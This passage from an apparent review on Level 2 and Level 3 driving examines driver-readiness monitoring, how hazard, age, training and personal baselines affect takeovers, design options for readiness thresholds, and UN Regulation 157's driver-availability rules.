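The published counts make the 95.1 per cent hard to interpret. Of the 1,620 videos, 654 were labelled "ready". If 50.16 per cent of the 1,222 training videos were "ready", as the paper states, only about 41 of the 398 test videos were. A model that always predicted "not ready" would then have been right for about 90 per cent of the test videos. The cross-validation result is more convincing, because such a model would be right for only about 60 per cent of the full dataset.

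Neither result shows how well Driver-Net would work on a driver who was not in its training data. Rezaei and Azarmi divided the data by video and do not report keeping any driver out of training. The 540 moments come from 30 drivers, an average of 18 each, so most drivers in the test set were probably also in the training set. The model may have learned how particular drivers sit or hold a tablet. The training and test totals are also not multiples of three, the number of camera views per moment, so at least one moment must have had views in both sets.

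*Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (Wu, Nartey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 85 studies, most published between 2021 and 2025. Most of the systems detect something narrower than readiness, such as distraction, drowsiness or gaze direction. The table compares three of them with the systems trained on human ratings.

| System | Data | What the labels describe | Result | Were the test drivers new to the model? |
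|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deo and Trivedi | 11 drivers on freeways | How ready the driver looked, 1 to 5 | Average error 0.449 | Three of six |
| Kazemi and colleagues | 15 clips of faces in a real car | How ready the driver looked, 1 to 5 | Average error 0.363 | Not established |
| Driver-Net | 30 drivers in a simulator | Whether the driver looked ready | 95.1 to 95.4% accuracy | None reported |
| AG-Net | Two versions of a distracted-driver dataset | Distraction | 99.7% and 96.65% accuracy | Not stated in the review |
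| Infrared gaze tracker | Infrared video of drivers | Where the driver was looking | 73.1 to 83.1% accuracy | Not stated in the review |
| Brain, heart and skin sensors | Simulator drives | Mental engagement | 82% accuracy | Yes, all of them |

The last system was 82 per cent accurate when tested on each driver in turn after training on all the others. This is probably a better guide to performance in a newly sold car than a higher figure from drivers included in the training data. However, the system needs sensors on the body, which, according to the review, ordinary car owners probably would not accept. Physiological signals also differ between people, so some researchers calibrate them to each driver.

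Camera systems avoid the wires, but their accuracy depends on conditions in the cabin. The infrared tracker's accuracy varied with the time of day and whether the driver wore glasses. Wu and colleagues likewise found that accuracy with colour, infrared and thermal cameras was often above 90 per cent in controlled conditions but fell when the light changed, the driver turned their head or something covered part of the face.

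Only 12 of the 85 studies directly involved Level 3 automation. Fewer than half reported accuracy, and only 22 per cent reported an F1 score, which is more informative when unready drivers are rare. Wu and colleagues judged 22 studies to have a high risk of bias in how they established the driver's true state, often because they relied on subjective labels. There is also no public set of recordings from realistic Level 3 takeovers for comparing systems, so nobody can yet say whether Driver-Net is better than the 2018 model.

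### The same driver facing a different hazard

All the camera systems in the table look only at the driver. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) tested how much the hazard matters compared with what the driver was doing beforehand. Thirty-eight drivers, about 28 years old on average, each completed six takeovers in a simulator at Villanova University. In half of the takeovers, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped, and in the rest, a stopped or crashed vehicle blocked the left lane. Before each takeover request, the driver had no other task, held a conversation, or did the spoken 2-back memory task that the Leeds researchers also used.

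The table starts from a takeover for the pedestrian with no other task, and gives the change when one thing differs.

| Measure | Pedestrian, no task | Crashed car instead | Conversation instead | 2-back instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first input to clearing the hazard | 15.1 s | −6.5 s | −0.4 s | +0.1 s |
| Average braking | 3.27 m/s² | −1.20 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| Separate braking actions | 1.11 | −0.50 | +0.14 | 0.00 |

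Only the differences between hazards were statistically significant. Speed also varied less when the hazard was the crashed car. The tasks had a few smaller effects. For instance, drivers who had been talking kept a steadier speed when they met the crashed car.

The size of the hazard effect is somewhat uncertain because the pedestrian always came earlier in the experiment, so drivers had more practice by the time they met the crashed car. The hazards also differed in urgency, predictability and the time available. A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse, since a driver may sensibly slow down and wait to see what a pedestrian does. Timing started at the driver's first input, so the results don't measure how quickly drivers responded. The team's companion paper, *Steering through Time* (2026), measures takeover time.

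The result for the tasks is narrower than the title suggests because neither task occupied the eyes or hands. The experiment therefore did not test the phones and tablets that lowered the Observable Readiness Index most. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out that the 2-back task shortened or lengthened the manoeuvre by about two and a half seconds.

Drivers may not have put much effort into the tasks either. They rated the 2-back condition as less mentally demanding than having no task, and their skin conductance rose less often. In the Leeds experiment, by contrast, the same kind of task doubled ratings of mental effort. Azimi and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have neglected the task to watch the road. They also suggest that supervising a car with nothing else to do is itself tiring, so a driver without a task is not necessarily ready to take over. They propose giving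 drivers a light, structured task during automation, but did not test whether this makes takeovers safer.

Despite these reservations, the experiment shows that any score computed from the cabin alone misses how the hazard ahead affects the time a driver needs. Before the request, a driver with no task would look much the same whether a pedestrian or a crashed car lay ahead, so a camera would give the same score both times. Yet one manoeuvre took nearly twice as long as the other.

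The car therefore has to combine the score with information about the road, as Du and colleagues' model did and as the Leeds threshold requires. Azimi and colleagues suggest that cars identify the type of hazard and warn earlier or more urgently about pedestrians. A Level 3 car can do this when it detects the hazard in time, but a Level 2 car often cannot, because its sensors can miss some of the hazards that most need a driver. The designers of a Level 2 car would have to choose a minimum score in advance, based on the hardest hazard they expect the driver to handle without a warning.

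## How drivers differ, and whether readiness must be judged person by person

A minimum readiness score has to suit the driver as well as the hazard. Two drivers with the same score may not be equally ready, and two equally ready drivers may get different scores. Three kinds of variation can cause this:

- lasting differences between people, such as age, skill and trust in automation;
- changes in one person during a drive, such as growing tired or becoming absorbed in a game;
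- differences in how the same state shows in people's pupils, heart rates or blinks.

A carmaker could allow for a driver who is always slow by issuing takeover requests earlier. A record of age and skill would not reveal that a driver slept badly last night, so the car has to monitor continuously to detect it. If two equally alert drivers have different heart rates, neither needs more time, but the car has to calibrate its monitoring to each of them.

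*Steering through Time* gives a rough idea of how much people differ from one another and how much each person varies. Thirty-seven drivers wore a wristband for the week before a simulator session and answered up to four short surveys a day. For each measurement, the researchers calculated what share of the variance came from lasting differences between people.

| Measurement | Share of variance between people |
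|---|---|
| Heart rate variability during sleep | 82% |
| Stress | 39% |
| Positive or negative mood | 33% |
| Arousal | 21% |
| Sleep quality | 15% |

Heart rate variability, which is how much the time between heartbeats varies from one beat to the next, was fairly stable in each person, so a device could learn a driver's normal level. Sleep quality varied so much from night to night that a driver's average is a poor predictor of how they slept last night. Some of that variation is probably noise, since people don't rate their sleep consistently on a five-point scale. Even so, a profile recorded when someone buys the car could not replace a check on the day.

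### Two drivers and one cut-off

In that study, heart rate variability averaged 67 milliseconds, with a standard deviation between people of about 33. A driver one standard deviation above the average would usually have a value of about 100, and a driver one standard deviation below would have about 35. Suppose, for illustration, that mental strain lowers both values by 40 per cent and that a car uses this fall as a warning sign.

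| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual value | 100 ms | 35 ms |
| Value under strain | 60 ms | 21 ms |
| Warning below 50 ms for everyone | Never | Always |
| Warning below 80% of the driver's usual value | Only under strain | Only under strain |

With the common cut-off, the car misses Driver A's strain and warns Driver B all the time. No single cut-off would work for both, because Driver A needs one between 60 and 100 milliseconds and Driver B needs one between 21 and 35 milliseconds.

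The personal cut-off will still misclassify some readings, because each driver's readings vary for ordinary reasons. The standard deviation within a person was about 15 milliseconds. If Driver A's readings vary that much and are normally distributed, about one in ten will fall below 80 milliseconds without any strain. The real figures also come from sleeping people, and a car would need values measured while the same people are awake and driving.

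Some researchers already score signals against a personal baseline. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) compared each driver's heart rate during a takeover with the same driver's heart rate during the task beforehand, and counted a change of at least two beats per minute as a rise or fall. This removes differences in resting heart rate, but the result depends on the driver's state when the baseline was recorded, so a car that recorded it while the driver was drowsy would treat drowsiness as normal.

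Personal baselines matter more when a camera system must estimate a hidden state, such as mental effort, from eye movements than when it applies a simple gaze rule. Anyone who looks at a phone for five seconds misses five seconds of traffic, regardless of their baseline.

### Why studies of age disagree

The largest meta-analysis of takeover times found no clear effect of age. Some individual studies have found that older drivers take over more slowly than younger ones. Others have found that they take over just as fast, in some cases with rougher braking.

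Liang and colleagues' 2026 review gives detailed results from two of these studies. In the first, Körber and colleagues (2016) gave drivers seven seconds to avoid a hazard at 120 km/h, in three densities of traffic, with and without a phone conversation. Averaged over the six conditions, older drivers took over after 3.1 seconds and younger drivers after 3.3. Heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds compared with light traffic, so traffic density affected takeover time far more than age did. In the second, Li and colleagues (2018) interrupted drivers who were reading, in light traffic and without urgency. Older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers 3.61, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small to moderate effect.

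Urgency may explain part of the conflict. Drivers with time to spare choose how long to look around, and older drivers may choose to look longer. The tasks also differed. A driver who is reading has to look up and probably put something down, while a driver who is talking can already be watching the road.

Clark and Feng (2017), in *Age differences in the takeover of vehicle control*, let drivers choose their own activities in a simulated Level 3 car. They compared 17 drivers aged 18 to 35 with 18 aged 62 to 81, and gave them 4.5 or 7.5 seconds' notice at about 72 km/h. Both groups responded to the notice equally quickly, though the longer notice improved the older drivers' response times more. The younger drivers mostly used electronic devices, while the older ones tended to talk. Older drivers may have kept up partly because talking is easier to stop than using a device. The result is a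 reasonable guide to how each group might behave in its own car, but it does not show how they would compare if both were doing the same activity.

Older drivers who were more absorbed in their activities also tended to brake harder. Braking first can compensate for slower decisions by giving the driver more time before reaching the hazard, but it can cause problems for the driver behind. Jing Feng, one of the researchers, told Insurance Journal (2016) that such braking could cause traffic problems, but that both older and younger drivers could take over safely and in time.

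A later experiment gave a less favourable result. *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024) compared 42 older drivers (average age 65.5) with 40 younger ones in a simulated Level 2 car. A hazard appeared after about 7 minutes and another after about 38. The older drivers took over later, braked or swerved more sharply and weaved more. Yet they were less drowsy and spent less time looking at other tasks, so a monitoring system that checked only for drowsiness and distraction would have rated them readier than the younger drivers.

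The "younger" drivers also differed between the two experiments. Clark and Feng's averaged 19.9 years old, so many had probably been driving for only a few years, while those in the 2024 experiment averaged 37.2. A 70-year-old may compare well with a novice but badly with a more experienced driver.

Older people who volunteer for simulator studies may be healthier and more confident than others their age, in which case the studies would underestimate how much age matters on the road.

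Even where average takeover times differ by age, age is a poor predictor of an individual's time. If the times in Li and colleagues' 2018 study follow a lognormal distribution, which has the long tail typical of takeover times, a randomly chosen younger driver would be slower than a randomly chosen older one about 37 per cent of the time. A car that allowed older drivers more time would therefore often give the slower of two drivers less.

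### Training and experience

Training may be a better guide to a driver's readiness than age. *It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel* (Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 105 takeovers by 33 drivers in the Leeds simulator. Twelve of the 34 people recruited had advanced driver training, for example as police or ambulance drivers. The Level 2 car issued a takeover request after a little over two minutes, and in the critical events a collision was three or four seconds away.

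The researchers trained a model to predict how soon each driver would brake or steer. They then calculated how much each input changed the model's predictions on average.

| Information | Average effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Advanced driver training | 0.215 s |
| Blink measure of fatigue | 0.126 s |
| Order of the event in the drive | 0.093 s |
| Driving experience | 0.089 s |
| Age | 0.078 s |
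| Time spent looking at the road | 0.077 s |

The model's predictions of response time were off by an average of 0.275 seconds. The model excludes several gaze measures that did not improve its predictions, including the gaze entropy that predicted collisions in the other Leeds experiment. The two results can both be right, because a driver can respond promptly and still choose an action that leads to a collision.

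The high ranking of personal characteristics may be misleading. Age, experience and training stay the same across a driver's takeovers, so together they can nearly identify the driver. With about three takeovers per driver, a model could learn that a particular 41-year-old firefighter is fast and then predict a fast takeover for the same person in the test data. Gonçalves and colleagues do not report keeping all of each driver's takeovers in either the training data or the test data. They describe the results as preliminary, and the monitoring company Seeing Machines partly funded the work.

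The training in this study covered driving, not supervising automation, and none of the drivers had used vehicle automation before. A police driver's skill may help once they recognise a hazard, but it does not help them predict which hazards the car will miss. Experienced drivers don't always take over earlier, either. In Sheng and colleagues' experiment, they acted later than the novices.

Experience with an automated car can change a driver's behaviour within minutes. *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024), from the German testing company DEKRA, describes a track study with the Technical University of Dresden. Forty-nine people aged 18 to 56, all new to highly automated driving, rode in a car that a safety driver secretly controlled with a joystick. They read, answered emails or did another activity of their choice. On an uneventful drive, they spent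 about 35 per cent of the time looking at the traffic and the instruments that matter for driving. This rose to about 44 per cent after a false alarm, and to 54 per cent after the car had drifted into the oncoming lane without warning.

A record of these drivers' habits from the first few laps would soon have been out of date. The change also may not last. In the Level 3 simulator study by Ebinger and colleagues, trust recovered fully after a failure.

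### Trust, driving style and past crashes

Trust affects whether a driver acts as well as how fast. In the Swedish track study, every driver who crashed reported high trust, although they gave those ratings afterwards. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 277 drivers waiting at car service centres in Hefei about their trust and intentions. They watched a 28-second video about automated cars but did no driving. Drivers who trusted the technology less were more willing to take over, and drivers under 20 were less willing than older groups.

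People may not do what they say they would, especially in a car they have never used. Drivers may also take over when they don't need to. Feng and colleagues cite a 2018 Californian report in which about 92 per cent of Uber's 70,165 manual interventions were preventive and stemmed from drivers' excessive caution. If a carmaker lowered every driver's trust in the automation, drivers might take over earlier in emergencies but also make thousands of needless takeovers at other times.

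Older people may also have different reasons for distrusting the technology. In Clark's *Limited Self-Driving Vehicle Automation* (2016), the thesis behind the age experiment, older drivers were more concerned than younger ones that such cars would be hard to use. A driver who takes over because the display is confusing would look much like one who takes over after spotting a hazard.

The evidence on driving style is mixed. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that defensive drivers took over sooner than aggressive ones, but *Towards Safer Automated Driving* (Kim and Jo, 2026) found no direct correlation between takeover time and how drivers described their own driving. Older drivers in that study tended to take longer. The study also predicted which drivers would take longer than four seconds, with 77 per cent accuracy.

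There is little evidence that past crashes predict how well drivers take over. Feng and colleagues asked about accidents in the previous three years, but the influences they highlight are trust, age, education and occupation. Crashes are also too rare to identify most risky drivers. If a typical driver has a 5 per cent chance of crashing in three years and a risky driver has twice that, nine out of ten risky drivers will have no crash in that time.

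### Does the car need to know who the driver is?

Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, tested whether lasting characteristics add anything once a researcher knows how the driver sees the task. Fifty-seven people each took over nine times in a simulator in Delft, with a seven-second time budget. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a visual memory task. After each takeover, drivers rated how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt. The difference is their perceived spare capacity:

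perceived spare capacity = perceived capability − perceived demand

Liang and colleagues also recorded 13 characteristics covering demographics, skill and style, including trust in the car and attitude to risk. Adding all 13 to a model that already used spare capacity did not significantly improve its predictions of takeover time. They suggest that the characteristics affect takeover time largely through spare capacity. The ratings already reflect how differently an anxious novice and a confident expert see the same traffic.

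This seems to contradict the Leeds result, in which personal characteristics ranked above most gaze measures. But the Leeds model used only what a camera could record, while the Delft model used the drivers' own reports of how they were coping. Personal characteristics may be useful when a car has no better information about the driver, and add little when it does.

A car cannot easily get that better information, because the Delft drivers gave their ratings after each takeover. By then they knew how it had gone, and a driver who had been slow might have rated the task as harder for that reason. To use spare capacity in a real car, engineers would have to estimate it before the takeover from signals such as eye movements and heart rate, which raises the problem of personal baselines again.

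### The AAA Foundation study

In *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023), Han, Liu and colleagues studied those signals and asked whether a model should adapt to each driver. The publisher was the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity funded mainly by motoring clubs and their members.

Thirty-two people with an average age of 26 used a fixed-base, three-screen simulator of a Level 3 car. While the car drove itself, they played Tetris, which kept their eyes off the road and their hands off the wheel. Several times, the automation reached a limit and they had to take over.

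The researchers recorded four kinds of signal before each takeover:

- where the driver looked;
- the size of the pupils;
- the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly under stress or excitement;
- heart rate.

They fed these into several kinds of machine-learning model to predict how well the driver would take over. A random forest predicted best. It combines the answers of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the data. The questions in one tree might be whether heart rate had risen and then whether skin conductance was above a certain level.

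Han and colleagues also varied how much of the recording the models used. Windows of 9 to 14 seconds before the takeover worked best, and the random forest did best with 11. Du and colleagues' earlier model did best with the last three seconds. A longer window suits skin conductance, which rises and falls over several seconds, but too long a window includes what the driver was doing before their present state began. Eleven seconds is therefore a sensible starting point for other tests, but not a general constant, because the best window in one set of recordings is partly due to chance.

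A car using this window could keep the latest 11 seconds of data in memory and update its estimate continuously, without waiting 11 seconds before each decision. But if the driver became alarmed or fell asleep two seconds ago, the estimate would still mostly reflect their earlier state.

Skin conductance contributed most to the predictions, followed by heart rate. Gaze contributed less, probably because all the participants were playing the same absorbing game and their gaze varied too little to separate good takeovers from bad ones. Gaze would probably be more useful for prediction in a Level 2 car, where some drivers watch the road while others look at a phone.

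Han and colleagues conclude that personalised models, which learn from the individual driver, have "great potential" to improve accuracy, but their summary gives no figure for the improvement. The idea is plausible because skin conductance and heart rate vary a lot between people, so a general model may classify a driver with naturally sweaty palms as stressed. However, one person supplies only a few takeovers in a session, which is very little data for training a model. The other 31 drivers supply far more examples, but their bodies respond a little differently.

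The second part of the study tried to help drivers instead of assessing them. When another vehicle was about to enter the driver's blind spot during a takeover, a red box appeared around the side mirror on the screen. Drivers had fewer collisions with this second hazard when the box flashed five times a second. Only 12 people took part, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. One practical advantage over a readiness score is that the car can use the warning without first deciding which drivers need help.

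### Personal models on public roads

The clearest figures on personalisation come from a much smaller study on Spanish roads, *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026). It recorded four men in a Toyota Prius with Level 2 software. Each wore a wristband that measured heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature, blood flow and movement. A co-pilot led them through 16 situations, such as looking away or taking their hands off the wheel. A model then sorted 30-second stretches of the data into four levels of awareness.

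| Data used to train the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same driver only | 93% |
| The other three drivers only | 54% |

The general models were more accurate than always guessing a driver's most common level of awareness, which would have been right about a third of the time. They were still not accurate enough to use in a car, and their errors differed from person to person. They recognised the lowest level 96 per cent of the time in one driver and 49 per cent in another.

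However, the way the researchers divided the data probably inflated the 93 per cent. Each 30-second stretch started three seconds after the one before, so consecutive stretches overlapped by 27 seconds. The researchers then assigned stretches at random to training and testing. With 70 per cent in the training set, about nine in ten test stretches had at least one immediate neighbour there. A model could therefore score well by recognising data nearly identical to its training data, which models tested on a new driver could not do.

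In a fairer comparison, Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues trained a model on three drivers, including the one they tested, and its accuracy was between 82 and 91 per cent. That is about 4 to 11 percentage points below the same drivers' personal models, which also benefited from the overlap. So most of the gain came from having some of the driver's own data, and excluding other people's data added less.

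Each driver took part in one intensive session, so nobody knows whether the personal models would have worked a week later. The wristband's motion sensor may also have picked up whether the driver's hand was on the wheel, which varied between situations. A stronger study would train a personal model on one drive and test it on another several days later.

### Who takes part in the experiments

Most of these findings come from people younger and more alert than those who will use the cars. The AAA Foundation's participants averaged 26 years old. Nobody in the DEKRA study or the 2025 Leeds analysis was over 56. The Delft researchers accepted only people who could drive without glasses, even though glasses can interfere with eye-tracking cameras. The four men in the Spanish study all had the university's permission to operate an experimental car.

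The most extreme case is *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested two Level 2 cars on a closed track near Chengdu with curves, stationary vehicles, dummy pedestrians and other obstacles. Two young, experienced and fully briefed drivers supervised the cars. Li and colleagues argue that these drivers were so attentive that their condition approximated that of SAE's fallback-ready user.

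SAE's term "fallback-ready user" sets a lower standard than one based on drivers who knew a hazard was coming, since a fallback-ready user may be reading when the takeover request comes. If the best-prepared drivers defined readiness, a typical owner would not qualify.

The study's main figures are weaker still, because neither measures how long the two test drivers, or anyone else, needed to take over safely. The study concludes that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds for takeovers that involve braking and 1.87 seconds for those that involve steering. The braking figure is the sum of 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time from the 2019 meta-analysis, and 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when the test drivers intervened for obstacles the cars had not recognised. But the drivers had been instructed to intervene only when a collision was two seconds away or less, so the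 1.40 seconds largely reflects that instruction. The steering figure is the sum of the same 1.40 seconds and 0.47 seconds, the time one of the cars took to leave its lane after warning the driver.

Li and colleagues call their figures relatively short reference values and say that cars should adapt to drivers who are less skilled or attentive. When a car warned of an obstacle and the driver had to act, the two test drivers took over 0.48 to 1.83 seconds later. DEKRA's 49 volunteers took 5.1 seconds on average to put their hands on the wheel after a clear request, and four never tried to take over. The gap shows how far a time budget based on briefed test drivers could be from what ordinary people need, though it does not measure skill, because the cars, warnings and tasks differed.

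Drivers did worse in the silent drift at DEKRA. Six took over late and only just kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 acted too late or not at all. These were mostly healthy adults of working age, so poor takeovers are not only a problem of old age.

### One limit for everybody

A carmaker has four main ways to deal with these differences. The simplest is to ignore them and set the same limit for every driver, such as a maximum time looking away from the road. Such a limit works from the first minute and needs no personal data. Drivers can understand it, and a regulator can test it with a stopwatch.

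The case against a common limit depends on the signal. A common limit on looking away is defensible because the danger comes from what the driver misses, but one on heart rate or blinks can misclassify people, as in the example of the two imaginary drivers. A common limit also protects drivers unequally. If a car allows everyone the same five seconds, a quick driver may have a comfortable margin afterwards and a slow one may have none.

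### Designing for the slowest drivers

The second approach applies one standard to everyone, based on the drivers who need the most time to take over. It protects those drivers without the car having to identify them, so nobody has to reveal their age or a medical condition.

This would require a much earlier warning. Under the same lognormal assumption as before, the slowest 1 per cent of older drivers in Li and colleagues' 2018 study would take about 10.3 seconds or more to respond. For younger drivers the figure would be about 9.6 seconds, so a carmaker would need roughly the same allowance even if no older people bought the car. Adding the average six-second buffer from the 2026 review gives a total of about 16 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car would need information about the hazard more than 540 metres ahead. That may be possible for roadworks marked on a map, but not for a lorry that has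 just broken down beyond a bend.

The estimate is probably too high for an emergency, because the drivers in that study had no reason to hurry. A very early request may also seem like a false alarm, but drivers do not always take longer to respond when given a longer time budget. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, average takeover time rose from 2.07 to 3.47 seconds as the budget grew from 3 to 11 seconds, then fell to 3.08 seconds when the budget was 15, so most of the extra time remained available for the manoeuvre.

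A carmaker could instead refuse automation to anyone who fails a demanding test of response speed. That would exclude some of the older and disabled drivers whom automation might help most.

### Calibrating to the person

Personal calibration measures what is normal for each driver, which should reduce false alarms for people with unusual signals. It can use the cameras many cars already have, but signals such as skin conductance would need a wristband or other contact sensor, which costs more and works only if the driver wears it.

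New drivers are the main practical problem. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues propose starting with a general model and moving gradually to a personal one, but they do not know how much data the change would require. Statisticians have a standard way to blend the two. The car estimates a driver's baseline as:

baseline = *w* × the driver's own average + (1 − *w*) × everyone's average

The weight on the driver's own data is:

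*w* = *B* / (*B* + *W*/*n*)

Here *B* is the variance between people, *W* is the variance within a person and *n* is the number of independent readings from this driver. With the figures from the wristband study, one reading of heart rate variability would get a weight of 0.82. One rating of sleep quality would get 0.15, and a week of daily ratings would raise that only to 0.55. Some baselines would therefore take minutes to learn, while others would take weeks.

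Until then, the car assesses the driver as if they were average. This is also when the driver knows least about the car. In a rented or shared car, this period could last the whole trip unless the driver's profile carries over from other cars.

A portable profile would be sensitive because it might reveal a heart condition, poor sleep or a habit of using a phone at the wheel, and an insurer or employer could want it. Removing the driver's name would not be enough to protect privacy. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues did not publish their raw recordings because they could not make them fully anonymous without damaging the data. Keeping the profile inside the car would reduce the risk but make it harder for researchers to check whether the system treats some groups unfairly.

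Calibration can also go too far if it lowers the level of safety required of a driver. A car should interpret eyelid position differently for a driver whose eyelids normally sit lower than other people's. But it should still warn a driver who normally looks at a phone for six seconds, because the habit is unsafe even if it is normal for that driver.

### The same chance of success for every driver

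The fourth approach makes that common level explicit. The car estimates the probability that the driver, in their present state, will handle a particular hazard in the time available, and requires the same minimum probability for everyone. If the estimate is below that minimum, the car could issue the takeover request earlier, slow down or decline to offer automation on that road. Drivers who need different amounts of time could then have the same protection.

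This approach fits the evidence best, because takeovers depend on the person, their current state and the scene together, but it is also the hardest to carry out. A driver who receives one request a month would need almost 25 years to complete the 299 crash-free takeovers needed to confirm a 99 per cent chance of success, and would have changed a good deal by then. The car would have to rely mostly on data from other people, using a model such as the Leeds one, which applies the same weights to every driver's signals. Its estimate would be least reliable for drivers who differ most from those in the experiments.

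In a Level 2 car, the estimate could cover only a typical hazard, because the car may not detect the real one.

For disabled drivers, the choice between these approaches could decide whether they can use the system. Someone who drives with hand controls has no reason to keep a foot near the pedals, yet a score like Deo and Trivedi's counts the distance from foot to pedal. A driver who cannot turn their neck far may check the traffic with mirrors and cameras, which a system that looks for head movements would miss. Judging these drivers by how likely they are to take over successfully would be fairer than judging them by how closely they resemble a typical driver. But no study described here set out to test disabled drivers, so a carmaker would first have to collect data on their takeovers to make that estimate.

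## Level 3 rules: how regulators decide that a driver is available

Regulators have to write a rule that a Level 3 car can apply to whoever sits in the driver's seat, because they cannot test how much time each buyer needs to take over. The first international rule for Level 3 was the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems. It first took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

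An automated lane-keeping system steers and controls speed on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions. The original rules capped it at 60 km/h. Since January 2023, it can go up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself when stopping because its driver is unresponsive. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four further supplements up to June 2025, covering topics such as data recording, electrical interference and lane changes, but no change to the checks on the driver.

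While a Level 3 system is on, it must do the whole dynamic driving task and handle its own failures, so the driver may stop supervising. The UN rules for Level 2, published by EUR-Lex, do not permit the driver to do this.

### Two signs in thirty seconds

Under Regulation 157, the car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a takeover request.

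Availability is harder to detect. The regulation gives four examples of what a car can monitor:

- use of a control that is reserved for the driver;
- blinking;
- eye closure;
- conscious movement of the head or body.

The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two such criteria have each shown, within the last 30 seconds, that the driver is available. If it can monitor fewer than two criteria, perhaps because something blocks the camera, it must also respond as if the driver were unavailable.

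That response starts with an immediate, distinctive warning, which continues until the driver reacts appropriately. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

Manufacturers choose the criteria, such as which movements count as conscious. They must document their reasons, and a technical service (the organisation that tests cars for the approval authority) assesses the evidence. Two approved cars could therefore classify the same driver differently. The regulation also sets no minimum probability that a driver who passes will take over safely, so it has no equivalent of the 99 per cent in the Leeds model.

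The rule is still much stricter than some earlier ideas. According to undated minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group discussed a proposal to check the seat or the seat belt, and to look every 15 minutes for any driver activity, such as adjusting the air conditioning. The British delegate said that sleeping "cannot be solved yet", and the car-parts makers' association said that no eye-recognition system was available for high-volume cars.

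### A driver dozes off

Suppose a man is watching a film on the centre screen while his car drives itself at 130 km/h. He blinks, turns his head and falls asleep. If the car does no more than Regulation 157 requires, the next minute could go like this:

| Time after the last signs | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 s | Classes him as unavailable and warns him |
| 45 s | Issues a takeover request and stops the film |
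| 49 s | Makes the request more insistent, with vibration or another signal he can feel |
| 55 s | Turns on the hazard lights and starts a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| 64 s | Comes to a stop |

At a constant speed, the car would travel almost two kilometres before the manoeuvre began. The last step assumes that the car brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally aim for during the manoeuvre. At that rate, the manoeuvre would take nine seconds and about 160 metres. Gentler braking would take longer.

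The times for the warning, the request and its escalation are the latest that the regulation allows. A car that detects closed eyes can act much sooner, because it may class the driver as unavailable at any time. But the ten seconds between the request and the manoeuvre are a minimum. The regulation sets no maximum in seconds, but before a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must issue its request early enough to stop in time if nobody responds.

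The sleeping driver gets 25 seconds of warnings before the car starts to stop. If he had been awake and reading when the car reached a limit, he might have had only ten seconds.

He might also wake at the first warning, move his head and blink. The car could then class him as available again and carry on driving, and he could fall asleep a minute later. The availability rules do not limit how often this can happen. The system is required to stay off only after a minimal risk manoeuvre has ended, and it must then stay off until he next starts the car.

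### Available but not attentive

Regulation 157 sets a different standard for whether a driver is attentive. A driver counts as attentive if the car confirms that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, that they are looking at the rear-view mirrors, or that their head movements are directed mainly towards the driving task.

A driver reading the news can be available without being attentive. The car may keep driving as long as it detects enough signs that the driver could respond. If the driver takes hold of the steering wheel after a takeover request, the car may switch the automation off in response only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive.

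But she has other ways to take over. If she steers against the automation, the force and duration needed to override it must depend partly on whether she is attentive. The regulation does not require an attentiveness check if she brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel, or if she presses the off switch. A driver could therefore take control by grabbing the wheel and braking while still looking at a screen. Many participants in Schömig and colleagues' simulator trials braked first even when they had no need to slow down.

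A driver can pass even the attentiveness check with one confirmed look at a mirror, but needs much more than that to know what the surrounding traffic is doing. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road evidence that drivers' attention to the road ahead takes at least 15 seconds to return to normal. The regulation does not include a test of situation awareness, and a car probably could not run one in the few seconds available.

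Some of its other rules make a poor takeover less dangerous. The car may weaken or ignore a driver's input that is about to cause a collision. After the driver takes over, the car may reduce its steering support gradually, which should help a driver who has lost the feel of the steering. It must not switch to a Level 2 mode by itself, since the driver could then think the car was still in charge.

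### What the ten seconds are for

The ten-second rule in Regulation 157 does not require the car to warn the driver ten seconds before a collision, and the car's sensors often could not detect a hazard that early. A system approved for 130 km/h must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds at that speed. Ten seconds of warning would require about 360 metres.

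The car therefore has to deal with a sudden hazard without the driver. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the Level 3 system operates. The system has to pass one approval test, without the driver's help, in which a vehicle ahead moves aside to reveal a stationary car, much like the hazard on the Swedish test track.

If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts to bring itself to a stop. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre immediately.

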